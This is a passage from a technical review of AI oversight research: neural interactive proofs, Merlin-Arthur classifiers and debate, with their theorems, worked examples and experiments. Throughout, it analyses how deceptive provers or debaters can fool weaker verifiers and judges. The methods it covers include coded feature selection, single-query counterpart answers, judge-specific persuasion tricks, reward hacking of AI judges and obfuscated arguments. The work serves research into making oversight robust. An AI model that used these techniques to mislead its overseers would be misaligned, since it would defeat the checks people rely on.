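Even the first condition can take a lot of data. To show that it sometimes holds, Hammond and Adam-Day consider a problem where the loss changes smoothly from one input to the next. They cover the input space with $K$ small regions and ask for a sample that is likely to hit every one. If the rarest region has probability $p_{\min}$, then

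$$m=\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-p_{\min})\bigr)}$$

samples are enough to succeed with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 regions, a rarest region of probability 1 in 10,000, and $\delta=5\%$, that is about 99,000 samples. Text and code are not smooth in this sense, because changing a single character can turn a correct program into a faulty one.

"Neural Interactive Proofs" also proposes adding a third player, an adversary. For each pair of prover and verifier, the adversary picks one true and one false claim to maximise the verifier's total error on the two, and that error becomes the verifier's loss. Proposition 10 shows that the approximate equilibria of the original game correspond to those of the three-player game, in which the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last.

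In the five-claim example, the adversary would respond to the 93.5% mixture by picking only D and E, which together make up just one input in 50 under ordinary sampling. The verifier would quickly learn to move weight away from rule 3. But the adversary must be able to produce any input and must know whether the claim about it is true. That is feasible for a program with a complete set of tests, but not for questions that nobody can answer without the prover.

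### Why Stackelberg equilibria are hard to compute

The verifier also has to take into account how the prover will respond. If $\theta_v$ and $\theta_p$ are the two networks' weights, and the prover always plays its best response, the verifier's loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL_v}{d\theta_v}=\nabla_v L_v-\nabla_p L_v\,\bigl(\nabla_p^2 L_p\bigr)^{-1}\nabla_{pv}L_p.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, with the prover held fixed. The second is the effect of the prover's reaction. (The paper's printed update rule omits a pair of brackets, which gives this second term the wrong sign.)

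A toy example with one weight per player shows what the second term adds. Let $L_v=(\theta_p-1)^2$ and $L_p=\tfrac12(\theta_p-\theta_v)^2$, so that the prover always copies the verifier, and start both weights at zero. The verifier's loss does not depend directly on its own weight, so its ordinary gradient is zero and its weight never changes. The full expression equals $-2$ at the start, so gradient descent increases the verifier's weight. The prover's weight follows, and both reach 1, where the verifier's loss is zero.

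The inverse in the middle is hard to compute because the matrix $\nabla_p^2L_p$ has one row and one column for each of the prover's weights. For a prover with a million weights, that is $10^{12}$ entries. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss a method that needs less computation, called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which replaces the inverse with the prover's step size. The verifier's update then accounts for a single training step by the prover instead of its full response. LOLA may fail to converge, but a combination of LOLA and a related method does converge near stable solutions.

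Neural Interactive Proofs also cites a result that if the prover learns much faster than the verifier, and the verifier uses the full expression, training is likely to end near a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The erasure-channel experiment used the opposite schedule, with five verifier updates for each prover update. A local equilibrium is also a much weaker guarantee than soundness, which covers every style of argument. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the prover's weights would fool the verifier more often, but a quite different style of argument still might.

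### Asking questions about graphs

The first experiment tests whether a verifier can learn to ask useful questions. It uses 10,000 pairs of random graphs, each with 7 to 11 vertices. In half of the pairs, the graphs are isomorphic (identical apart from their labels), and the prover tries to convince the verifier of this.

Both players are graph neural networks, which update their description of each vertex from its neighbours, once per layer. The prover has five layers and the verifier has two. A two-layer network can't distinguish graphs that still look the same after two rounds of comparing neighbourhoods, a procedure known as the Weisfeiler–Leman test. About 70% of the non-isomorphic pairs need more than two rounds to tell apart. If the two-round limit applies exactly, the best the verifier can do alone is to accept all of these along with the isomorphic pairs, which gives an accuracy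 of about 65%.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained each protocol with ten random seeds. With nip, the verifier learned to classify "valid instances" almost perfectly. The one-message game, debate and a two-prover version of nip brought no improvement. Interaction helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to use the answers.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* attributes the success of nip to a simple strategy. The verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks for a similar one in the other, and if the prover can supply it, the graphs are probably isomorphic. In the one-message game, the verifier can't ask for anything. Graph isomorphism is in NP, since a list of which vertex corresponds to which is a short proof, but a single message in this experiment is too short to hold that list. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of asking questions when messages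 are short, but gives no evidence about problems beyond NP.

A deceptive prover could also defeat the simplest version of the strategy. If two graphs look the same after two rounds, every vertex in one has a counterpart in the other with the same two-round description. The prover can always answer with that counterpart, and a verifier with two layers could not detect the deception. To detect it, the verifier would have to make linked queries, such as picking two neighbouring vertices and checking that the prover's answers are also neighbours. The reported accuracies don't show whether the trained verifiers do this, because they were measured with provers trained alongside the verifiers. Training a prover against a frozen verifier on only the hard non-isomorphic pairs would test this directly.

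### Finding bugs by questioning a stronger model

In the second experiment, the claim is that a Python program solves a programming problem. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 problems from APPS, a public collection, each with a correct human-written solution. They asked GPT-4o-mini to add a subtle bug to a copy of each solution, and kept the copy if it was still valid Python but failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters. They held out a tenth of the data for testing.

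GPT-4o played the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The prover was instructed to argue for acceptance whether or not the program worked, in answers of at most 150 words. The verifier asked questions one at a time, then accepted or rejected the program. Training used eight rounds of expert iteration, which means fine-tuning each model on the conversations that earned it a reward. As in the OpenAI study, each round restarted from the original models.

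All protocols did somewhat better on the test problems than a verifier trained alone. The best were nip and its two-prover version, which improved accuracy by around 11%. There are three reasons not to read this as a gain in robustness.

Some of the benefit comes from interacting with a stronger model. Even before fine-tuning, the verifier was more accurate with the prover than alone at every level of difficulty. An explanation of a program can be useful even if it comes from a prover whose goal is to get the program accepted.

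Expert iteration also weakened the baseline, because it keeps only the conversations in which the verifier decides correctly. The lone verifier started out rejecting most programs, so it was trained on few correct acceptances and became even less likely to accept. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the right answer during training (80% at first, falling gradually to zero), the lone verifier's average accuracy rose sharply. The other protocols' averages changed only a little, some up and some down. Part of the original gap was therefore due to the training method.

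Finally, *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes the advantage of nip and its two-prover version as a lower rate of rejecting correct programs. This is an improvement in completeness, and a verifier can reject fewer correct programs without becoming any harder to fool.

### Ten samples are not an attack

Hammond and Adam-Day also measured something closer to the worst case by running each trained pair ten times on every test program and counting the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier, and the two-prover version did best. The modified training improved this measure for every protocol.

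This count is reasonable because repetition can correct a verifier that is wrong 30% of the time on a program, but not one that is always wrong. However, it misses many serious errors. If the verifier is wrong about a program with probability $e$, it is wrong ten times in a row with probability $e^{10}$. For $e=0.8$ that is 11%, so nine in ten such programs don't count as failures, even though a majority vote would get them wrong.

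More importantly, all ten arguments come from the prover that the verifier trained with, so they can't reveal a weakness that only an adapted prover would exploit. Nobody searched for a better prover. A frozen-verifier test would do this by continuing to fine-tune the prover, GPT-4o, on arguments that got faulty programs accepted, while keeping the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, fixed.

The same samples could at least provide a stricter test that counts the faulty programs for which any of the ten arguments succeeds. If each argument for a faulty program has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds about 65% of the time, while the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion. The program would look safe by the published measure even though it would be easy to exploit in practice.

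Both experiments also omitted the adversary and the Stackelberg updates, a limitation that Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge. The code experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the models to imitate successful conversations. The results are therefore evidence about letting a verifier ask questions, not about what happens at the equilibria of Theorem 8. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

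### Work since then

In slides for a conference talk in April 2025, Hammond and Adam-Day say that reaching these equilibria is "challenging" and that training algorithms still have a long way to go. They planned to test new algorithms, tasks and protocols, and the effects of scale. Their project page lists later provers for debate, trained by preference optimisation from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the listing contains no robustness results.

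Later theoretical papers do not consistently use worst-case losses, and the theorem in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* keeps the 2021 requirement of zero soundness error.

Other researchers also use questioning, but they design the protocol by hand. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that the classical results behind PSPACE don't transfer directly to this setting because they assume the computation has an exact mathematical description, such as a program. The classical protocols don't apply if some steps of the computation consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement. The correspondence between nip and PSPACE has the same restriction, so we can conclude little from it about open-ended work that only people can assess.

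In the protocol of *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. This is possible with an AI model but not with a human witness. The restored prover has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit. The protocol handles computations that consult an outside source, and it doesn't need cryptography or a truthful prover. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the original computation. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input, which can be far shorter than the computation.

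## Merlin-Arthur classifiers: guarantees against a prover of limited strength

The equilibrium theorems so far assume that a good protocol is available. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) instead proves a guarantee about trained networks from two error rates measured on test data. The networks don't have to be at equilibrium, and no perfect rule has to exist. But the guarantee depends on how well the hostile prover searches.

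The verifier, Arthur, has to classify an input such as a photograph but sees only part of it, called a feature. One of two provers, Merlin or Morgana, picks the feature. Merlin tries to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana tries to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them picked it, and may answer "don't know". As in FindThePlus, the provers can't invent evidence, because they can only show parts of the real input.

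Suppose every photograph shows either a boat or an island, and all of them contain sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea in boat pictures and the sky in island pictures, and Arthur would classify perfectly from features that carry no information about the class. The collaboratively trained pairs of 2021 could use the same kind of code. Morgana breaks Merlin's code by showing the sky in a boat picture. Arthur then does better to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat.

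Let $A_c(z)$ be the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class after seeing feature $z$, and $A_0(z)$ the probability of "don't know". If Merlin picks $M(x)$ and Morgana picks $\widehat M(x)$, the losses are

$$L_M=-\log A_c(M(x)),\qquad L_{\widehat M}=-\log\bigl(A_0(\widehat M(x))+A_c(\widehat M(x))\bigr),$$

$$L_A=(1-\gamma)L_M+\gamma L_{\widehat M}.$$

Merlin minimises $L_M$, Morgana maximises $L_{\widehat M}$, and Arthur minimises $L_A$. (The paper's formula for $L_{\widehat M}$ closes the logarithm's bracket too early.) If Arthur gives 0.2 to the right class, 0.7 to "don't know" and 0.1 to the wrong class, the loss is 1.61 on a feature from Merlin but 0.11 on one from Morgana. Raising the weight $\gamma$ therefore makes Arthur more cautious.

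### From two error rates to a bound

The theorem concerns the average precision of Merlin's features, $\Pr(M)$. Merlin picks a feature from a randomly drawn input, and a second input is drawn from all those that contain this feature. The precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. With two equally common classes, a precision of 50% means that the features are uninformative.

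The bound uses five quantities:

- $\epsilon_c$ is the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to give the right class with Merlin's feature, in whichever class is worse.
- $\epsilon_s$ is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class, again in the worse class.
- $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.
- $\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, measures how strongly misleading features cluster in a few inputs.
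- $\alpha$, the relative success rate, measures how well Morgana searches compared with Merlin.

Unlike the worst-case errors of Hammond and Adam-Day, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are averages over the inputs in a class, so a test set can estimate them. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(M)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

If the classes are balanced and the precision is at least $p$, with $p\ge\tfrac12$, a feature carries on average at least $1-H_b(p)$ bits of information about the class, where $H_b(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

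### Fish, fruit and clustered features

An artificial set of 14 images shows why the bound needs $\kappa$. The first class has six images, each with a different fish, and one image with six fruits. The second class has six images, each with a different one of those fruits, and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur picks the class that matches. This strategy fails only on the two images with six objects, so $\epsilon_c=\epsilon_s=1/7$. But each fish and each fruit appears in one image of each class, so the precision is only 50%.

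Morgana can't expose this code more often, because the features that would fool Arthur are packed into two images. For a set of features $F$, let $F^*$ be the inputs that contain at least one of them, and let $P_l$ and $P_{-l}$ be probabilities within the two classes. Then

$$\kappa=\max_{l,\,F}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\in F^*,\ \text{class } l}\left[\max_{z\in F,\ z\subseteq y}\frac{P_{-l}(z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*)}{P_l(z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*)}\right].$$

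If $F$ is the six fish, the one crowded fish image contains all of them, but each fish appears in only a sixth of the single-fish images, so the ratio is 6. With $\kappa=6$ and $\alpha=B=1$, the theorem correctly guarantees a precision of 36%, which is too low to be useful. Without $\kappa$, the formula would give a false guarantee of 71%.

Wäldchen and colleagues can't measure $\kappa$ on real data. They prove that it is at most the number of possible features in an input, which for image patches of a fixed size and shape is roughly the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel image, this bound is too weak to help, because limiting the damage from $\epsilon_s$ to 5 points when $\epsilon_c=0.05$ would require Morgana to succeed on no more than about one image in 16,000. They therefore assume that $\kappa$ is moderate, and argue that Merlin would have trouble finding an exploitable cluster that also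 works on unseen images.

### When a later attacker searches better

The relative success rate compares the two provers on inputs where both have something to find. Let $F_l^*$ be the inputs that contain at least one feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class $l$. Then

$$\alpha=\min_l\frac{P_{-l}\bigl(A(\widehat M(x))=l\mid x\in F_l^*\bigr)}{P_l\bigl(A(M(x))=l\mid x\in F_l^*\bigr)}.$$

The numerator of $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate at passing off the other class as $l$, and the denominator is Merlin's success rate at honestly proving $l$. If Morgana searches exhaustively, $\alpha$ is at least 1. Exhaustive search is feasible for small tables of data because there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns out of 14.

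Suppose the measured errors are $\epsilon_c=5\%$ and $\epsilon_s=1\%$, with $\kappa=B=1$. What they guarantee depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Precision is at least | Information is at least | Inputs open to attack with Merlin's features, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 0.67 bits | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 90.0% | 0.53 bits | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 85.5% | 0.40 bits | 10.5% |
| 0.02 | 60.5% | 0.03 bits | 52.6% |

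The last column follows from the definition of $\alpha$. Morgana succeeds on at least a fraction $\alpha(1-\epsilon_c)$ of the vulnerable inputs, so those inputs make up at most $\epsilon_s/(\alpha(1-\epsilon_c))$ of their class.

For example, suppose each vulnerable image has one misleading feature among 10,000, and the Morgana used for testing tries 1,000 at random. It finds the feature about one time in ten, so a measured $\epsilon_s$ of 1% means about 10% of the images are vulnerable. Assuming $\alpha=1$ would give a precision of 94%, but the measurements support only about 85%. A later attacker who tries all 10,000 features would fool Arthur about ten times as often as the Morgana used in the test.

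Even a correct $\alpha$ limits only attacks that reuse Merlin's features. Arthur might accept some feature that Merlin never shows and the tested Morgana never found. The theorem's conclusion about Merlin would still hold, but it would not limit how often a stronger attacker could succeed with that feature. The theorem therefore guarantees less robustness than its use of the word "soundness" might suggest.

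Wäldchen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large in practice if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. Their counterexample shows that equal power may not be enough. Each image in one class has $k$ non-zero pixels, whose values add to a fixed number $s$. For each of these images, some image in the other class contains the same $k$ pixels among many more. Merlin shows the $k$ pixels for the first class, and any $k+1$ non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur checks for a sum of $s$ or a count of $k+1$, and is always right.

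The $k$ pixels are not evidence of the first class, because images of the second class contain them too. To exploit this, Morgana must find $k$ pixels that add up to $s$ in an image with many non-zero pixels, which is the subset sum problem and is NP-hard. With $k=10$ and 100 non-zero pixels, she has about $1.7\times10^{13}$ combinations to choose from, while Merlin has only one. The same search algorithm can therefore succeed for Merlin and fail for Morgana, so the code still works.

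Moving from a test set to deployment adds two more terms. With $N$ test inputs per class, the bound on $\epsilon_s$ at confidence $1-\eta$ is

$$\epsilon_s\;\le\;\epsilon_s^{\text{test}}+\epsilon_{\text{dist}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2N}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is the largest difference in probability that the test and deployment distributions give to any event, taken within each class. With 1,000 inputs per class and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 4.7 points. The premises of the guarantee are at least explicit: the data must not change much, and Morgana must be strong enough. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine an auditor who tests a company's hiring classifier with the auditor's own Morgana, and they note that the result depends on whether this Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin.

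### Codes with and without Morgana

Two experiments tested whether Morgana prevents codes in practice. In one, Arthur saw a single column of an 11-column census record and had to classify the person as a man or a woman. The task stood in for a classifier that hires only men, and a penalty $\beta$ discouraged Merlin from revealing the "sex" column.

| Morgana's weight $\gamma$ | Penalty $\beta$ | What Merlin showed | Result |
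|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | High completeness |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | The code worked, but Morgana could exploit it |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex, despite the penalty | High completeness |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | Completeness of 45%, close to chance |

In the second row, Merlin is clearly using a code. Education is a weak predictor of sex, but Merlin's choice to show it revealed the answer. When Wäldchen and colleagues added the columns for marital status and family relationship, Merlin reached 71% completeness under the larger penalty, mostly by showing the relationship. This is consistent with the theorem, because the relationship column is itself informative about sex.

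The other experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur learned to classify the digits 1 to 5 with few errors even from very small sets of pixels, although the pixels became less informative. The researchers measured the code by taking the uncertainty that the pixels leave about the digit and subtracting the maximum uncertainty consistent with Arthur's error rate. For example, if the pixels leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty but Arthur errs only 5% of the time, which allows at most 0.39 bits, at least 1.1 bits must come from Merlin's choice of pixels. With Morgana present and $\epsilon_s$ below 5%, this measure fell to zero even for small sets of pixels, and Arthur made more errors instead.

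In both experiments, the codes appeared when Morgana was absent or had no weight. The constructed subset-sum example is the only case where a weak Morgana lets a code through. It is therefore unknown how strong Morgana must be for codes to disappear.

The researchers also compared the bound with the actual precision on MNIST for the pairs 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. They estimated the precision by searching the data for other images that shared Merlin's feature. One feature of a 4, for instance, occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. They tested Merlin and Morgana as optimisers run separately on each image, as trained networks, and with Merlin as a network and Morgana as an optimiser. The bound stayed below the estimate each time. It was close for large features but fell sharply for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits.

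Wäldchen and colleagues take this as evidence that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are moderate. The result shows that the bound held on these digits, but it could have held even with a large $\kappa$ if Merlin never found the features that exploit it. The trained Morgana may also have been weak. Its learning rate was one hundredth of Merlin's, and the researchers report that such a network struggles to learn against a sound Arthur and recovers slowly if Arthur becomes vulnerable. Running the per-image optimiser against an Arthur trained with this network would show how much the network missed.

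A later paper, *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), applies the game to encoded concepts and runs into the same problem. It notes that an exhaustive search for the best Morgana is infeasible on high-dimensional data.

### Hiding evidence from a language model

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the protocol to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the text. They choose what to hide with AtMan, which hides one word fragment or sentence at a time and records how Arthur's answer probabilities change. Merlin keeps the evidence for the right answer, while Morgana hides text to make a wrong answer more likely. Training weights Merlin's version of the text at 0.5, and Morgana's version and the original at 0.25 each.

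The table shows soundness after ordinary fine-tuning and after Merlin-Arthur training. Soundness here is the share of questions on which Arthur avoids a wrong answer when given Morgana's version of the text, counting only questions that Arthur answers correctly from the full text.

| Question set | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26% → 90% | 28% → 92% | 24% → 92% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84% → 96% | 78% → 97% | 84% → 98% |
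| TriviaQA | 91% → 91% | 95% → 93% | 92% → 85% |

The gains on HotpotQA were large, and accuracy on the original text stayed about the same. On TriviaQA, soundness didn't improve for any of the three models. This Morgana can only remove text, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adds a false sentence. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that Arthur would treat misinformation in a document as proof.

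Their version of the bound leaves out $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, which amounts to setting both to 1. In the fish example, that step turned a precision of 50% into a claimed 71%. They argue that the provers have comparable strength because both use AtMan, but the subset-sum example shows that a shared method doesn't guarantee this. AtMan also tests each sentence separately. If two sentences both state the answer, hiding either one alone may change nothing, so Morgana could overlook both.

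Their information scores are also hard to check. On TriviaQA, the 1-billion-parameter model's completeness and soundness round to 99% and 91% after both kinds of training, but its information score is 0.03 after one and 0.29 after the other. The published formula gives about 0.55 for both.

Parcalabescu, a co-author of the paper, reports in a later article also titled *Bounding Hallucinations* that AtMan's choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search over every selection. This is the closest this work comes to measuring Morgana's strength, though agreement between selections is not the success ratio that defines $\alpha$. The check must also have been limited to short texts or large units, since 40 sentences allow about a trillion selections.

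Parcalabescu also claims that a weak Morgana makes the certificate "only pessimistic", but a weak Morgana lowers the measured $\epsilon_s$, which raises the certificate if $\alpha$ stays fixed at 1. If Morgana never fooled Arthur, the certified precision would be $1-\epsilon_c$, even if Merlin and Arthur were using a code like the sea and the sky. The claim would be right for a weak Merlin, which raises $\epsilon_c$ and so lowers the bound.

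The article's most practical test used 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which the case file didn't settle. An internal model with 30 billion parameters recognised 20 of the 22 as unsettled after Merlin-Arthur training, compared with 11 after training on the same data without the protocol. The best of the four commercial models tested recognised 16. Each model answered each question only once. The gaps were accidental, so the results don't show how the model would do against someone who chose what to leave out.

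## Debate: a second prover as a check on the first

In debate, two provers argue in front of the same verifier, usually called the judge, and each can reply to the other. Merlin and Morgana don't reply to each other, because Arthur sees a feature from only one of them before deciding. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems that know more than the person judging them.

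A rival could protect even a judge with exploitable weaknesses. Let $a(x,m)$ be the probability that the judge accepts a false claim $x$ after message $m$, and $a(x,m,r)$ the probability once a rival has replied with $r$. The best a lone attacker can do is $\max_m a(x,m)$, but against a rival it is only

$$\max_m\,\min_r\,a(x,m,r).$$

Suppose a judge accepts a false claim with probability 0.9 when the prover supports it with an invented statistic. If the rival's reply with the real figure lowers that probability to 0.1, the judge still has the weakness, but the prover gains little by exploiting it. The judge only has to recognise a good reply to the false message, rather than see through the message unaided.

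But the rival may be the dishonest one, and its misleading reply could lead the verifier to reject a true claim. Debate therefore works only if every false message has a convincing answer and every true claim has some argument that survives all replies. Irving and colleagues summarise this as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

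### The zero-sum game and its complexity result

Both debaters see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge is not a player in this game, so the equilibrium is between the two debaters and does not improve the judge's decision rule.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge such that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that the "yes" answers to such a problem can take the form

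$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1,$$

where $q$ is the question and $H$ is a quick check. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until $H$ confirms that she is right.

For example, there are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice claims 170, she must say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if her two numbers add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge has done about ten additions and one test, and doubling the range adds only one round.

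This result depends on two strong assumptions. One is that both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to count the primes himself to know which half contains the wrong count. The other is that the judge applies the right $H$ without error. A learned judge may be wrong about some final positions, and an optimal debater would steer the argument towards one of them. The 2021 theorems also assume a perfect checking rule, though here the rule only has to settle the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

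They also ran a small experiment with a fixed judge, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. An honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing pixels to reveal, but could not falsify them. Both debaters simulated 10,000 games per move with full access to the judge, so this resembles message optimisation with a rival present.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, lie may change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
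|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column gives the judge's accuracy, and the other two give the share of images on which the honest debater won. Lying was much harder when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit. The baseline shows the judge random pixels rather than pixels all chosen by a liar, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the protection came from having a rival.

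A rival debater can protect the judge only from errors that the rules let it expose. The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only non-zero pixels, so the honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a line.

### Debaters optimised to persuade

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. For the main comparison, the debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. The language-model judges had no further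 training, but the human judges went through a training phase first.

| Help given to the judge | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The single adviser, called a consultant in this literature, argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always agreed with it would score 50%, so the language model judge, which scored 54%, gained very little from the adviser.

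The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive advisers. In a tournament between 20 debaters, arguing for the right answer was an advantage, especially for stronger debaters. However, choosing the best of 16 samples is mild optimisation, and the debaters were models already trained towards honesty. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

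In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) took optimisation further by training the debaters' weights. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time, and then kept it fixed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated copies of itself and learned to prefer speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Advisers trained in the same way also became more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

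Arnesen and colleagues then separated the possible reasons for debate's advantage:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides, even though neither adviser had seen the other's case. One-round debates, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as two-round ones. The judge therefore benefited mainly from comparing the evidence, with little sign that refutation, the mechanism the theory relies on, helped.

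The rival seems to have changed what the provers learned. The trained debaters' win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For the advisers the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they partly learned tricks specific to the judge they trained against.

This is encouraging, but neither study trained a debater only to win with false answers while the judge and the honest opponent stayed fixed, which would be a close counterpart of the frozen-verifier test. In self-play, whenever the attack improves, the defence improves equally.

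### When the judge can already see the evidence

In both studies, debaters had information that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covers a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text to the judge rather than from better checking.

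Later work shows that debate can sometimes help even when no evidence is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, compared with letting the judge hear only the proposer. In those three, the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, rose by 14 to 16 points with the main prompts, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two.

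Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Like Arnesen and colleagues, they found no measurable benefit from further rounds of rebuttal. They did not train any of the models to persuade.

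People and models may also differ as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after, still not far above chance. A single adviser made no significant difference. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

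Under stronger optimisation, debaters can still learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues report that this happened in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, although reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge also improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning. They credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces such exploitation compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback. That paper still lists making judges harder to exploit as future work. So a rival debater can reduce exploitation of a fixed judge, but no experiment has shown that it prevents exploitation entirely.

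### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even with a perfect judge, debate can fail if the honest debater can't locate the lie. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false. To know which, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he picks a range at random, Alice splits it into ten more, and he has to guess again.

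This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, it had already arisen unprompted in experiments. In the prime number example, Bob could avoid the problem by showing the judge the result of the fast test, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

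Suppose an argument has 1,000 elementary steps, which the debaters reach by splitting it ten ways three times, and exactly one step is false. Alice's chance of winning then depends on what Bob can compute:

| Bob's ability | Alice wins if she lies | Alice wins if she is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Can find any flaw | 0% | 100% |
| Can only guess where it is | 99.9% | 100% |

Alice cannot win by lying if Bob has unlimited computing power. If he has to guess, honesty is still her better strategy, but only by 0.1 percentage points. An exact equilibrium would be honest in both cases. When Bob guesses, however, training would need about 1,000 debates to catch a single lie, and a pair of debaters within 0.1 points of equilibrium could include an Alice who always lies. For the 600-digit number, honesty's advantage is practically zero.

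The 2018 theorem covers only the first row of this table. Its equilibrium depends on Bob having a reply that no real debater could compute, so we can't use the theorem to predict how debaters with limited computing power will behave.

### Writing out the whole argument

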